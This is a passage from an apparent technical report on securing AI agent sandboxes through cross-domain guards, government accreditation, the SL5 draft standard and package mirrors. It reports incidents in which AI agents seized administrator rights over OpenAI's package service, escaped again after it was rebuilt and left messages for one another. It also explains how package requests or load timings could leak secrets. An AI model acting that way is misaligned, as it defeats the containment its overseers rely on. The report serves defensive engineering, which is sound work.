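Administrators can undo a guard's protection without touching its filters. The Australian guide lists misconfigured and unpatched equipment among the internal threats to a cross-domain solution. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* describes a related mistake called management bypass, in which an organisation builds several layers of defence for ordinary data but lets administrators' traffic bypass them. An attacker who reaches the management system can then change the rules those layers enforce.

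OpenAI's package service, though not a guard, is a public example of losing administrative control. Once agents had administrator rights over it, stricter rules for package requests would not have restored the boundary.

The Australian Signals Directorate requires administrators to manage gateways over a secure path isolated from all the connected networks. It also requires separation of duties, which the *Fundamentals* guide explains is meant to prevent any one person from being able to change every component from end to end. In an agent sandbox, this means neither the agent nor the service that delivers its packages should hold credentials for the guard.

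Operators also have to check that the guard works as they expect. The Australian manual requires tests after every configuration change and at least every six months. For cross-domain solutions, it also requires a review of sample events every three months. The test after a change is more useful for agent operators. OpenAI's agents got through a rebuilt service within two days, so a test every six months would be far too slow by itself.

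### Files that people carry around the guard

Staff can bypass a guard by carrying files to another machine on a USB drive. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are public examples of attackers and malicious insiders compromising air-gapped systems through removable media. It treats the drive as a temporary connection between the two networks. This is harder to attack continuously than a permanent link, but without content checks it can still give an attacker a foothold on the protected side.

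Many people who bypass a guard mean no harm. A guard that takes days to approve a routine file gives them a reason to look for a quicker way. The Australian guide therefore advises designing a system that users will be willing to use, which is a security measure as much as a convenience. In an agent sandbox, an engineer might copy in a missing package by hand because a long experiment is about to fail.

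It is better to apply the same checks to files that arrive by hand than to ban drives, because a ban would leave no way in when the guard breaks down or does not support a necessary file type. In its guidelines on data transfers, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks organisations to log every transfer, including those on removable media. The log should ideally record who authorised the transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. The operator should also log the name, version and hash of each hand-carried package, so that if the package later proves malicious, they can find every sandbox that received it.

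## How governments assess and approve cross-domain equipment

A guard needs several approvals from different bodies before a US agency can use it to connect a classified network to a less trusted one. Suppliers often call a guard "certified" well before it has all of them.

| Decision | What it covers | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Product certification | A seller's stated security claim | A national certification body |
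| Laboratory assessment | A whole cross-domain solution, tested away from its future site | An approved laboratory |
| Listing for government use | The systems that agencies may choose from | A central government office |
| Site authorisation | One installation, with its actual connections and rules | An official who accepts the remaining risk |

Some data diodes have EAL7+ ratings, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency gave an EAL4+ rating to the diode in ST Engineering's *CyberTransporter 5000 series*. These ratings are product certifications, and neither allows a US agency to use the product as a cross-domain solution.

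Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* says that a system has passed its laboratory assessment and is "certified", but is still awaiting listing. Everfox says more precisely that a completed test for the government's list lets agencies begin approving its guard for their own environments. Accreditation, the formal decision to accept the risk of using a system in a particular place, comes only with site authorisation.

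### The central office and Raise the Bar

The US list belongs to the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). The office began work in 2017 and was formally created in February 2019, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department presentation (Adam, 2024). It writes the security requirements, oversees testing and advises agencies. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it also researches threats to cross-domain solutions and shares its findings.

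The US requirements for cross-domain solutions are called Raise the Bar. They apply to every cross-domain solution that the US government operates and to those developed for sale through its foreign military sales programme. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) says the requirements were introduced because past systems were "deficient from a development, deployment and use perspective". The policy dates a revised version of the strategy to November 2017, and *Cross-Domain Solutions*, a page from the supplier Mercury, dates the first version to 2016.

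In October 2024, the latest version of the design requirements that Adam listed was 4.1, from July 2022. Adam says the office updates Raise the Bar every year, so there may be a newer version. Outsiders can't easily check because the office keeps its library on Intelink, a government network.

### Independent filters in a fixed order

The main design principles are public. Suppliers abbreviate them as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable), and Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists them among the features of a secure design. NIST's general catalogue of security controls covers much the same ideas in more detail.

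One control in the catalogue, *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms* (reproduced by myctrl.tools), calls for redundant and independent filters for each type of data. Independent filters use different code and different supporting libraries, and run as separate processes. NIST's example is a pair of filters for JPEG images built on two suppliers' JPEG libraries, so that a flaw in one library doesn't let a file through both. Operators have to find or write two filters for each new file type they want to admit.

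The filters also have to run every time. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines* describes a control that arranges them in sequence. Suppose a guard checks images with filters A and B. In a linear pipeline, B receives only A's output, and only B's output reaches the protected network, so an image can't skip either filter. In a parallel design, one component sends the image to both filters and another combines their results. A mistake in either component could release an image that only one filter had checked. NIST warns that parallel designs for a single data type generally create this kind of problem.

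A filter can also crash. Another control, in the copy at myctrl.tools, requires software to confirm that each filter finished without errors and in the correct order. NIST distinguishes a filter that rejects a file from one that stops unexpectedly. The difference matters because a guard that released every file no filter had rejected would also release a file that crashed every filter.

Finally, there should be no way around the checks. The control reproduced in csf.tools' *SC-46* puts an enforcement mechanism between the two sides' network interfaces. If the mechanism is software, the operator should avoid creating any logical path between the interfaces that could bypass it. OpenAI's package service fell far short of this design, because agents that took it over had no further check to pass.

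### From the laboratory to the site

An agency that thinks it needs a cross-domain solution first contacts its own cross-domain support office, which may conclude that the agency doesn't need one. If the agency does, Adam recommends buying a listed system, or paying for changes to one, before considering a new design. A new design takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars.

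Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* describes the approval process for a new design. The developer first documents in detail how the design meets the government's requirements, which is usually the longest phase, and the central office reviews the documents. An approved laboratory then checks that the system works as specified and tries to break into it. Owl says this assessment takes six to nine months. It produces a technical risk rating, which officials consider alongside the risks from the data and from the partner at the other end. A sponsoring agency often pays the fees, but an AI company acting on its own wouldn't have a sponsor.

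Changes made after an assessment need further testing. According to Adam, a full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use, while a "delta" assessment covers everything that has changed since the previous assessment. A regression assessment covers fixes for problems that the laboratory found.

A system that passes can join the central office's Baseline List. According to Adam, the Defense Department requires a system to be on the list before anyone deploys it. Owl's account is unclear about the order, because it mentions listing both before and after site authorisation.

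The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announces one such listing. The laboratory developed X-ARBITOR itself, and the system transfers data in both directions between many networks at once. It handles structured formats such as XML and complicated ones such as Microsoft Office files and PDFs. Although the developers had more than 25 years of experience supporting an earlier system, X-ARBITOR still spent "months" in laboratory assessment. Listing allows military and intelligence sites to select it for networks up to Top Secret, but each site still needs its own authorisation.

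After installation, assessors retest the system while it is connected to everything it will work with, and check that its configuration matches the approved one. An authorising official then signs to accept the remaining risk, usually for that specific type of use. If the networks have different owners, several officials may have to agree. The system then needs regular patches and inspections, and a new accreditation every year.

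Anthropic's evaluations most obviously lacked a site assessment. No laboratory test of the sandbox software would have found the unnoticed internet connection, because the mistake was in how someone had set up the installation.

The closest official parallel to supplying an agent with packages comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the US military. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that the agency may now use an Amazon cross-domain solution between its unclassified and classified "software factories", shared environments for developing software. Moving data between them had often meant burning CDs by hand. Mohseni doesn't describe the filters, so the case doesn't show how well they inspect code. It does suggest that accreditation need not slow down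 each transfer, because the long wait is for approval of the path, and files can then move faster than they did by hand.

### Reporting a break-in next to the guard

Until June 2026, US agencies also had to tell the NSA's director if someone compromised a network hosting a cross-domain solution, even if the guard itself was not compromised. This requirement came from the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (2022), known as National Security Memorandum 8, and applied wherever one side of the solution connected to a national security system.

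The same memorandum ordered agencies to keep an inventory of their cross-domain solutions and confirm that usable logs existed. They also had to install the latest authorised patches, report progress towards Raise the Bar and identify any lack of funding that hindered it.

President Trump rescinded Memorandum 8 on June 12, 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), keeps the NSA in charge of testing cross-domain products. The NSA now sets requirements for these products through the Committee on National Security Systems, which includes defence, intelligence and budget officials.

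The replacement orders new standards, with thresholds, for incidents on or affecting national security systems, but it has no separate reporting rule for networks that host a cross-domain solution. The NSA's director had 60 days to recommend the standards, the committee had another 60 to update its policies, and agencies have 60 more to adopt the updated policies. If each step took the full 60 days, agencies would finish around December 9, 2026. The committee also had to decide which directives issued under the old memorandum to keep, so parts of the old reporting duty may remain in those directives.

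An attacker who controls the machine on the outer side of a guard can keep sending files until one gets through. Agent sandboxes should therefore follow the old rule that whoever runs that machine reports a break-in to the guard's owner immediately, without waiting for evidence that anything crossed.

### Britain, Australia and New Zealand

Britain's NCSC publishes security principles for cross-domain solutions. Under a principles-based approach, the designer must argue that the system achieves a stated aim, and the assessor must judge that argument. This approach can accommodate a new kind of data before anyone has written a detailed requirement for it, but two competent assessors may disagree about the same design. A long list of specific requirements is easier to test against but slower to adapt.

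The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a cross-domain solution is more often a combination of general-purpose and specialist components than a single appliance. An appliance alone, or a diode with no other enforcement, is not enough for cross-domain security (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). An operator who buys several well-tested parts therefore still has to check whether they are safe together.

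New Zealand's GCSB manual, revised in November 2025, is more prescriptive about which connections are allowed. An agency must use a cross-domain solution to connect a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret network to any other network. The agency must not let data flow directly from a Secret or Confidential network to an unclassified one, or from a Top Secret network to anything below Secret. A highly classified system that needs the internet must connect through an intermediate system of lower classification. The cross-domain solution itself takes the highest classification of the networks it joins.

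The New Zealand manual is more flexible about products than the US rules are. It says a cross-domain solution *should* use products that have passed a high-assurance evaluation, and it refers agencies to Australia's list of evaluated products. If a product isn't on that list, GCSB can advise on it. However, agencies must consult GCSB about the design of a solution for a Secret or Confidential network, and must follow its directions. Case-by-case advice is perhaps practical for a small country, whereas the United States relies on a central list to avoid reassessing the same product for every agency.

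Most of the British, Australian and New Zealand guidance is public, so it is a better starting point than Raise the Bar for an AI company, even one in the United States.

### What the Security Level 5 draft requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt so far to write such rules for AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top level in a 2024 scheme by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It describes protection that could plausibly stop the most capable state attackers, whose operations the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is meant to help make this protection available to leading AI companies by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

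The draft calls for an air-gapped network. All outside data must first enter a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated screening checks the data for malicious content, including poisoned training data and instructions designed to subvert a model. Data that passes may move inside, and the rest is quarantined. People then review either all the quarantined data or a sample large enough to show whether the screening works.

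These requirements don't mention diodes or guards. The draft includes them only in passages quoted from NIST, which give one-way hardware and high-assurance guards as examples of ways to control the flow of information. A company could use a guard for the screening, but a diode is harder to fit in because a strict air gap excludes any automated connection, even a one-way one. Having staff carry disks in from the staging area would satisfy the draft more clearly than a diode.

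Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available screening defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they make research on better ones part of the standard. They also want companies to record which version of a detector screened each item, so that the companies can rescreen old data after a major improvement to the detector. An operator of a package mirror could keep the same record with little effort.

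Inside the air-gapped network, the draft puts the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", named after the numbers that make up a trained model. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. AI models design and run their own experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network, where code doesn't need a full human review. Most agent sandboxes would therefore be in this less restricted part.

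Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft sets no figure, but the idea is easy to illustrate. If a model occupies 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second, copying it out takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 185 days. A stolen password of a few dozen bytes would leave in less than a thousandth of a second. The cap protects something very large and does almost nothing for small secrets, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls wherever a model isn't much larger than the output the enclave needs to send.

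The draft treats a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, as a form of insider threat. It says defences against foreign states would also help considerably against this threat, but leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

A company's own chief security officer or site security manager, instead of a government accreditor, approves the secure facilities that house the network. This may be the scheme's weakest point. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

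It is also unclear how much an air gap would slow research down. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the team's projects include building the air gap and measuring researchers' productivity, and the team is prototyping mock data centres in coordination with AI companies.

### Should AI companies borrow accreditation?

The best reason to borrow this kind of assessment is that AI companies have judged their own boundaries poorly. For example, when OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations with a rebuilt package service, agents soon escaped again. A delta assessment would have required someone outside the team to attack the rebuilt service before the evaluations resumed. That person might have missed the new flaw too, but would not have been waiting to restart an experiment. More generally, Foundation for American Innovation's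 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that AI companies either treat their infrastructure like an ordinary data centre or improvise controls without a consistent, proven basis for assessing them.

Accreditation would also require an operator to decide which types of data may enter and to write the decision down. This is useful even if nobody ever inspects the system, because an engineer who wants to admit a new file type then has to ask for it instead of loosening a proxy rule.

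But this timetable is poorly suited to AI development. The OpenAI incident lasted 74 days from the first known attempt on the package service to public disclosure, less than half as long as the shortest laboratory assessment that Owl describes. Companies change models, tools and test environments every few weeks, so an approval that covers only one configuration could be out of date before it is granted. Operators must also choose between leaving a known flaw open until a patch is authorised and installing the patch immediately, which means running a system that nobody has assessed.

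The published schedule also seems suited to testing against attackers who work at a human pace. A laboratory can have a few specialists attack a guard for several months and reasonably hope that they have tried most of what a similar team would try later. Agents can pool their discoveries much faster, as they did at OpenAI, although speed matters less if the guard is small and has few flaws. The sensible response is to have closely supervised agents attack the guard before every deployment and after every change, while human assessors continue to review the design and the results. This could make the testing faster and harder to pass.

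Cost and secrecy are further obstacles. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* says that the requirements increased assurance but also made designs more complex, affected customers' costs and led to the loss of some suppliers. Owl sells equipment that meets the requirements, so it has more reason to overstate the assurance than the drawbacks. A company that can't read the full requirements can still follow the NIST controls, but it can't honestly claim to meet Raise the Bar.

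Data formats are the hardest problem, because accreditation works best when the permitted data is narrow and stable, such as fixed-format military messages. Python packages use only a few archive formats, so a laboratory could assess a guard that unpacks them and checks their names and signatures. New versions of a package wouldn't require a new assessment. But the assessment would cover only how the guard handles the archive, so an accredited guard could still deliver a malicious package that complies with its rules.

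For most agent sandboxes, the full US process would cost too much and take too long for what it establishes. Companies that run dangerous evaluations can still adopt its most useful parts. Someone outside the team should test the installed system with its real connections, and again after each change. The company should name in advance the person who will accept the remaining risk, and that person should not be someone whose experiment is waiting for the sandbox.

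## Package mirrors: freshness, integrity and malicious code

Packages that cross the boundary through a diode, through a guard or on a disk usually end up in a mirror, from which the agent installs them. A mirror lets the operator decide in advance what the agent can install. It also keeps any malicious package that was on the registry the day the packages were copied.

### Building a mirror

Suppose an operator wants a data-analysis sandbox to have pandas, a Python library. Pandas depends on several other packages, including python-dateutil, which depends on one called six. If six is missing from the mirror, the installation fails. A program called a resolver finds these indirect dependencies. It reads the metadata of each requested package, picks versions that satisfy every constraint, adds their dependencies to the list and repeats until there are none left to add. It must do this for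 the sandbox's operating system, processor and Python version, because all three affect which files will work. The result is a lockfile, a list of exact versions with a hash for each file.

Resolving dependencies can run code from source packages, so the operator should do it on a disposable machine with no credentials, or accept only wheels. If the mirror includes source packages, it also needs whatever those packages need to build.

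An operator who copies a whole registry can mostly skip this step. Bandersnatch, PyPI's official mirroring program, can copy everything or filter by package name, requirements file, platform, project size or number of recent releases. After the first copy, it fetches only changes. The copy can lag PyPI by up to about an hour, according to *From bandersnatch*, in the documentation for the rival program velodex. The sample settings in Bandersnatch's *Mirror Configuration* allow only three downloads at a time, to avoid overwhelming the registry.

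Other registries need other tools. *A better way to scrape crates.io*, a post on the Rust programming language's forum, is by a user who had to burn Rust packages to disc and carry them into a closed environment. The user started from the registry's index, which listed 188,000 packages and 1.6 million versions. The guide *downloading crates io*, on pietroalbini.pages.dev, also recommends the index because the registry limits how fast crawlers may query its main interface.

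Once the files are on the outside machine, the operator checks them, writes a manifest listing every file and its hash, signs it and sends everything across. A machine inside the boundary verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes. It then switches to the new snapshot in a single step, so an agent never sees an index page that refers to a file still in transit.

The mirror's index should stay frozen between snapshots. An agent that repeats an install command before the next snapshot then gets the same files, and a new release can't reach a sandbox until that snapshot is taken. Posit's *PyPI Mirror* describes a commercial product that offers dated snapshots. The installers pip and uv can also ignore files uploaded after a chosen date, but the agent controls the installer in its sandbox and could change the setting. Freezing the mirror's index avoids this problem.

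### Storage and daily updates

PyPI's live statistics page lists the total size of the registry's files as 43.6 terabytes. *Mirror Size*, a Debian page, lists the package archive for Debian, a version of Linux, as 5,569 gigabytes.

PyPI (2026) reports a larger figure, about 100 terabytes of package archives in its storage. Part of the difference may be old files, which a mirror doesn't need. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *pypi exabyte year one person safety team* reports that in spring 2026 the registry had about 36 terabytes of live files and another 36 in cold storage, left over from deleted releases and abandoned uploads.

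No official figure gives the volume of a daily PyPI update, but a rough estimate is possible. In March 2026, piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 8,234,245 versions of 736,344 packages, which makes the average version about 5.3 megabytes. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. If each file were as large as an average version, the daily update would be:

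10,700 files × 5.3 megabytes ≈ 57 gigabytes

*PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) finds that weekly releases have risen 30% since 2025, which would bring the figure to about 74 gigabytes. This estimate is probably too high because many versions consist of several files, though new files may be larger than old ones.

Debian (2026) publishes status reports from individual mirrors. A mirror in Mexico City received 9.4 gigabytes in a single update on January 22, and one in Riga received 20.6 gigabytes in an update on January 7. Judging by the serial numbers, each was probably the third update of its day, so a full day's total may be a few times larger.

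| | PyPI | Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | 43.6 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Time to send it at 10 gigabits per second, without overhead | 9.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| New data | Up to roughly 74 GB a day | 9 to 21 GB in one update |

Neither transferring nor storing the updates is difficult for an AI company. Even over a diode running at 1 gigabit per second, PyPI's daily update would take about 10 minutes. An operator who kept every file would need at most 27 more terabytes of storage after a year.

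Filtering saves a lot of space. Six projects that contain only nightly test builds of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, take up 1.76 terabytes, or 4% of PyPI. Leaving out the source code and the packages for every processor type except 64-bit Intel and AMD cuts the Debian archive to about 1.2 terabytes. According to the velodex documentation, most mirrors serve a set of packages thousands of times smaller than PyPI. A set 2,000 times smaller would be about 22 gigabytes.

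### Complete and partial mirrors

If an operator copies everything uploaded to a registry before a certain date, nothing the agent does affects what crosses the boundary. The agent can install any package that existed on that date without revealing its choice outside the sandbox.

An agent using a partial mirror will eventually need a package that the mirror lacks. It can do without the package, or a request can leave the sandbox so that someone can add it. One choice among PyPI's versions can carry up to log₂ 8,234,245 ≈ 23 bits, so a list of 50 requested versions could carry about 1,150 bits, or 144 bytes, which is more than enough for a password. Even without a request form, the logs of failed installs are a return path if staff read them and add the missing packages.

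The operator can avoid this by choosing packages from public download statistics or from the lockfiles of similar projects, and updating the selection on a fixed schedule. But even a complete mirror of PyPI contains nothing newer than its snapshot and nothing from other registries.

A complete mirror is also worse than a selected one at keeping out malicious code. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers publish most PyPI malware as new packages, often under names that resemble popular ones, and people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. An agent that misspells a name may install malware from a complete mirror, while a selected mirror would return an error. The complete mirror therefore protects secrets better but protects the integrity of the work less well. A reasonable compromise is to copy everything except recently created projects, a rule that still doesn't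 depend on what the agent wants.

### What each integrity check proves

Operators can run several checks before a file enters the mirror, and it is easy to expect too much of them.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lockfile | The file has the same bytes as when someone made the lockfile | It was already malicious then |
| Signature or provenance | A particular person or build system produced the file | An attacker controlled that person's key or that build system |
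| Reproducible build | The published source code produces exactly this file | The source code is malicious |
| Malware scan | Nothing in the file matches the scanner's rules | The malware is new or well disguised |

A lockfile must include hashes so that an installer can detect when a package's contents have changed under the same version number. PyPI points out that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and version numbers. Some distribution channels let a publisher change what an existing version number refers to. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that attackers did this to Trivy, a security scanner, in March 2026.

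Lockfiles work well against sudden attacks on popular packages. When attackers published malicious versions of the JavaScript library axios in March 2026, SANS, a security training organisation, found that lockfiles had protected organisations that pinned an earlier version. Many users do not pin versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs of the Python package LiteLLM were fetching whatever version was newest.

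Provenance is signed evidence of where a file came from and how it was built. On PyPI, a project can use Trusted Publishing, in which its build system receives a short-lived token for each release instead of keeping a permanent one. Such releases can carry attestations, which are signed statements that link the file to that build system. Only 17% of uploads in 2025 had one, so a mirror that required attestations would have excluded five in six new files. A milder rule would be worth adopting, in which the operator holds back a release for review if it has no attestation and the project normally provides them.

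A reproducible build gives the same output, byte for byte, whenever anyone builds the same source code with the same tools. Two parties who build the package separately and get the same file know that neither build machine added anything. Making a build reproducible takes effort because ordinary builds pick up timestamps, file order and details of the machine. Zarov and colleagues use many of the same methods to stop agents from passing off existing programs as their own work. They build the agents' Rust programs offline with a fixed set of tools, allow only dependencies with known fingerprints, and ban build scripts. An operator who applied these rules to a whole mirror would have to exclude or adapt many packages.

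Package scanners have the same limit as virus scanners. According to Datadog's *dependency cooldowns*, the company's scanner, GuardDog, can detect a malicious package only when it has rules for the signs the attacker leaves. Lists of known malware are also incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that public advisories did not cover some of the packages in one long-running campaign, so a tool that relied on those advisories would have let them in.

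A file that passes all four checks may still be harmful, because a hash, a signature and a faithful build do not show what the code does, and a scan covers only known threats.

### Compromised releases in 2025 and 2026

LiteLLM is an unusually clear test of provenance because attackers compromised it twice in the same year by different routes. It is an open-source program that gives other software a single interface to many companies' AI models, so its users tend to keep valuable keys where it runs.

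In March 2026, after the compromise of Trivy, attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and used it to upload malicious versions that collected credentials. LiteLLM then adopted Trusted Publishing. Its *security townhall updates* also describes plans to run tests, scans and releases in separate environments and to let users verify that a release came from the project.

These changes were sensible but did not address the weakness behind the October attack. Martin (2026) reports, in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, that the company accidentally made an internal key public in May. It removed the file but never revoked the key, which gave an attacker a way to reach the project's code months later. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious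 release and to approve it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, confirms that the project's own release pipeline then published it.

Cornelißen (2026) adds in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the pipeline had also signed the malicious version. A provenance check would therefore have passed, because the file did come from LiteLLM's build system. A reproducible-build check would probably have passed too, because the attackers appear to have changed the source code that the pipeline used.

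The table compares these attacks with others from the same period.

| Attack | First warning | Time on the registry | Malicious downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | Not published |
| axios, March 2026 | 6 min | 2 h 54 min | Not published |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Not published | 1 h 44 min | About 49,000 |
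| Eight npm packages, from August 2023 | Not published | Campaign ran for about three years | About 40,000 |

The attack on telnyx, another PyPI package, came from the same Trivy compromise. The axios times come from Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* puts normal axios traffic at roughly 100 million downloads a week. At that rate, there would have been about 1.7 million downloads while the malicious versions were available, though installers with a pinned version would not have received them. The last row is the MALFEX campaign, which Arghire (2026) reported in October in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*.

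### Waiting before admitting a release

Attacks on popular packages usually end within hours, so a mirror could refuse every release until it is a few days old, a practice developers call a dependency cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces the practice to 2019, when the updating tool Renovate added a delay because the npm registry let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the motive in 2025 and 2026. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), Renovate has since made three days the default for npm packages in its recommended settings. Willison notes that GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, adopted the same default in July 2026.

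Willison (2025), in *21st November 2025*, relays programmer William Woodruff's argument that cooldowns work because most such attacks are effective for only a few hours. The table supports this. A three-day wait would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases and those of telnyx and axios, all of which were removed within four hours. It would also have blocked the npm packages that attackers altered in September 2025, which were available for about two hours according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

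For an agent's mirror, delaying new packages by a week seems better than delaying them by three days. PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours in 2025, but the slowest took four days, not counting the time before anyone reported the malware. In August 2026, PyPI had only one and a half full-time employees for development, maintenance and a growing number of security reports, plus one for support requests. It relies heavily on outside researchers who scan new packages.

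However, no practical wait would have stopped the MALFEX packages. The fast cases are also the ones that people noticed quickly, and nobody knows how many slow ones remain undiscovered. John Strand, quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that waiting assumes malicious activity is "obvious and immediate". His example is the attack on the compression tool XZ Utils, in which the attacker first spent years gaining the project's trust. An attacker could also write malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual wait. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the fair point that waiting alone can't establish whether a release is safe, although Sonatype sells a product supposed to help with that.

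Another objection is that somebody has to install a release before its malware is found, so if everyone waited a week, everyone would discover the malware a week later. This is partly true. According to Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys*, the March attack on LiteLLM came to light because a bug in the malware crashed a machine that had installed it. If nobody had installed it, or if the attacker had been more careful, discovery might have taken much longer.

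But automated scanners also find malicious releases, so detection does not depend entirely on victims. A scanner at the security company Socket flagged the malicious dependency in axios within six minutes of its publication. The registry took nearly three hours to remove the affected versions, so the early warning helped only users who waited before installing. Enough people install new releases immediately that one more operator waiting makes no difference to detection, though that could change if almost everyone waited. Operators who want to help with detection can install new releases during the wait on a closely monitored machine with no real credentials, and report what they find.

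Waiting also delays fixes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* cites earlier work that associates outdated dependencies with security risk. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a sceptical reply to Woodruff, argues that users often can't wait for security patches and expresses doubt that waiting is effective. Waiting doesn't help against ordinary programming mistakes either, because they can stay in a package for years before anyone finds them.

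The risk from the delay depends on what the software does. A flaw in a data-analysis library is less dangerous in a sandbox that nobody outside can reach than on a public web server, where strangers can send it input. But the agent itself can attack the mirror server, the isolation software and anything else that stands between it and the outside. Those need patches immediately, so an operator should not apply the package waiting period to them.

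Dependabot and Renovate exempt security updates from the wait by default. A mirror can do the same, but the operator should base each exemption on an independent advisory, not the release's own description. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen publishing account could skip the wait by calling a malicious release a security fix.

The refresh schedule matters as much as the wait. With a seven-day wait, a new release reaches the sandbox after seven to eight days if snapshots are daily, but can take more than five weeks if they are monthly. Infrequent snapshots also give some of the same protection as a wait, since a malicious release that is available for two and a half hours has only about a 0.3% chance of being in the registry when a monthly copy is made. If the copy does include the release, however, the mirror keeps serving it after the registry has removed it. Operators therefore need to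 send lists of withdrawn packages across the boundary more often than they send new snapshots. These lists are tiny and can use the same one-way path.

### Code that runs on installation or arrives later

Many npm packages include scripts that run automatically on installation, and installing a Python source package runs its build backend. Disabling install scripts in npm, or accepting only wheels in Python, removes the easiest way for malware to start. SANS lists disabling install scripts and using lockfiles among the measures that protected organisations from the axios attack.

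Attackers have already adapted to installation tests. In September 2026, they compromised both the npm and PyPI packages of MemOS, a program that gives AI agents long-term memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, found that the packages stole developers' secrets. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, the malware ran when someone used the code normally, not when they installed it. An operator who only installed the package as a test would have seen nothing unusual.

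A sandbox with no outbound connection and no valuable credentials protects against this kind of malware more than any installer setting does, but the malware can still corrupt the agent's results.

Some packages and agent skills download more code when they run. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep showed why this defeats a prior review. They used a skill whose script named a dependency without pinning its version, so it would install the newest version each time it ran. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a review of such a skill "establishes nothing about what will run later", because the malicious version may not exist yet. Pinning the version and its hash solves the problem with almost no effort.

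A frozen package index fixes the version that a skill's script installs, even if the skill's author did not pin one. When the script requests the newest version, it gets the newest one in the snapshot, which is the one that was there during the review. This protection lasts only until the next snapshot, so the operator should repeat the review whenever a new snapshot changes the version the script gets.

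Programs that download files from somewhere other than a registry fail in an isolated sandbox. For example, a package for controlling web browsers may try to download a browser. A missing file can lead an agent to look for a way around the boundary, as happened at OpenAI, so operators benefit from finding these failures in advance. They can run representative tasks in a disconnected copy of the sandbox, log every attempt to reach an outside address, and add the missing files to the next snapshot. If people or fixed scripts do the test runs, the agent's choices don't influence which files are added.

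### The mirror server as a target

Every agent that installs packages has to connect to the mirror, so agents could take it over or leave messages on it, as they did with OpenAI's package service. Even without a route to the internet, an agent that controlled the mirror could change what other agents install.

The mirror should accept only read requests from agents. Bandersnatch produces a directory of ordinary files, which the operator can serve with a very simple web server that has no permission to write to the disk. Velodex downloads, caches and serves packages, and hosts private ones, in a single program. This is convenient for a company's developers, but it gives agents more functions to misuse, including a place to upload files. A read-only mirror also needs no accounts or passwords that an agent could steal.

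Agents should not share anything on the mirror that they can change. The safest arrangement is a separate mirror for each sandbox, which is practical only if the mirror is small. Giving each of 1,200 sandboxes a complete copy of PyPI would take about 52,000 terabytes of storage. Giving each a 22-gigabyte selection would take about 26 terabytes, which is less than one complete copy.

Alternatively, the operator can store the packages once and attach them to every sandbox as a read-only disk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection doing much the same with supporting images. The installer can read packages from a local directory, so this setup needs no mirror server. The sandboxes still share the underlying storage, and an agent might be able to tell from loading times which files another agent has recently read. This channel can carry much less information than a message board,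 but an operator who relies on agents being independent should still measure it.

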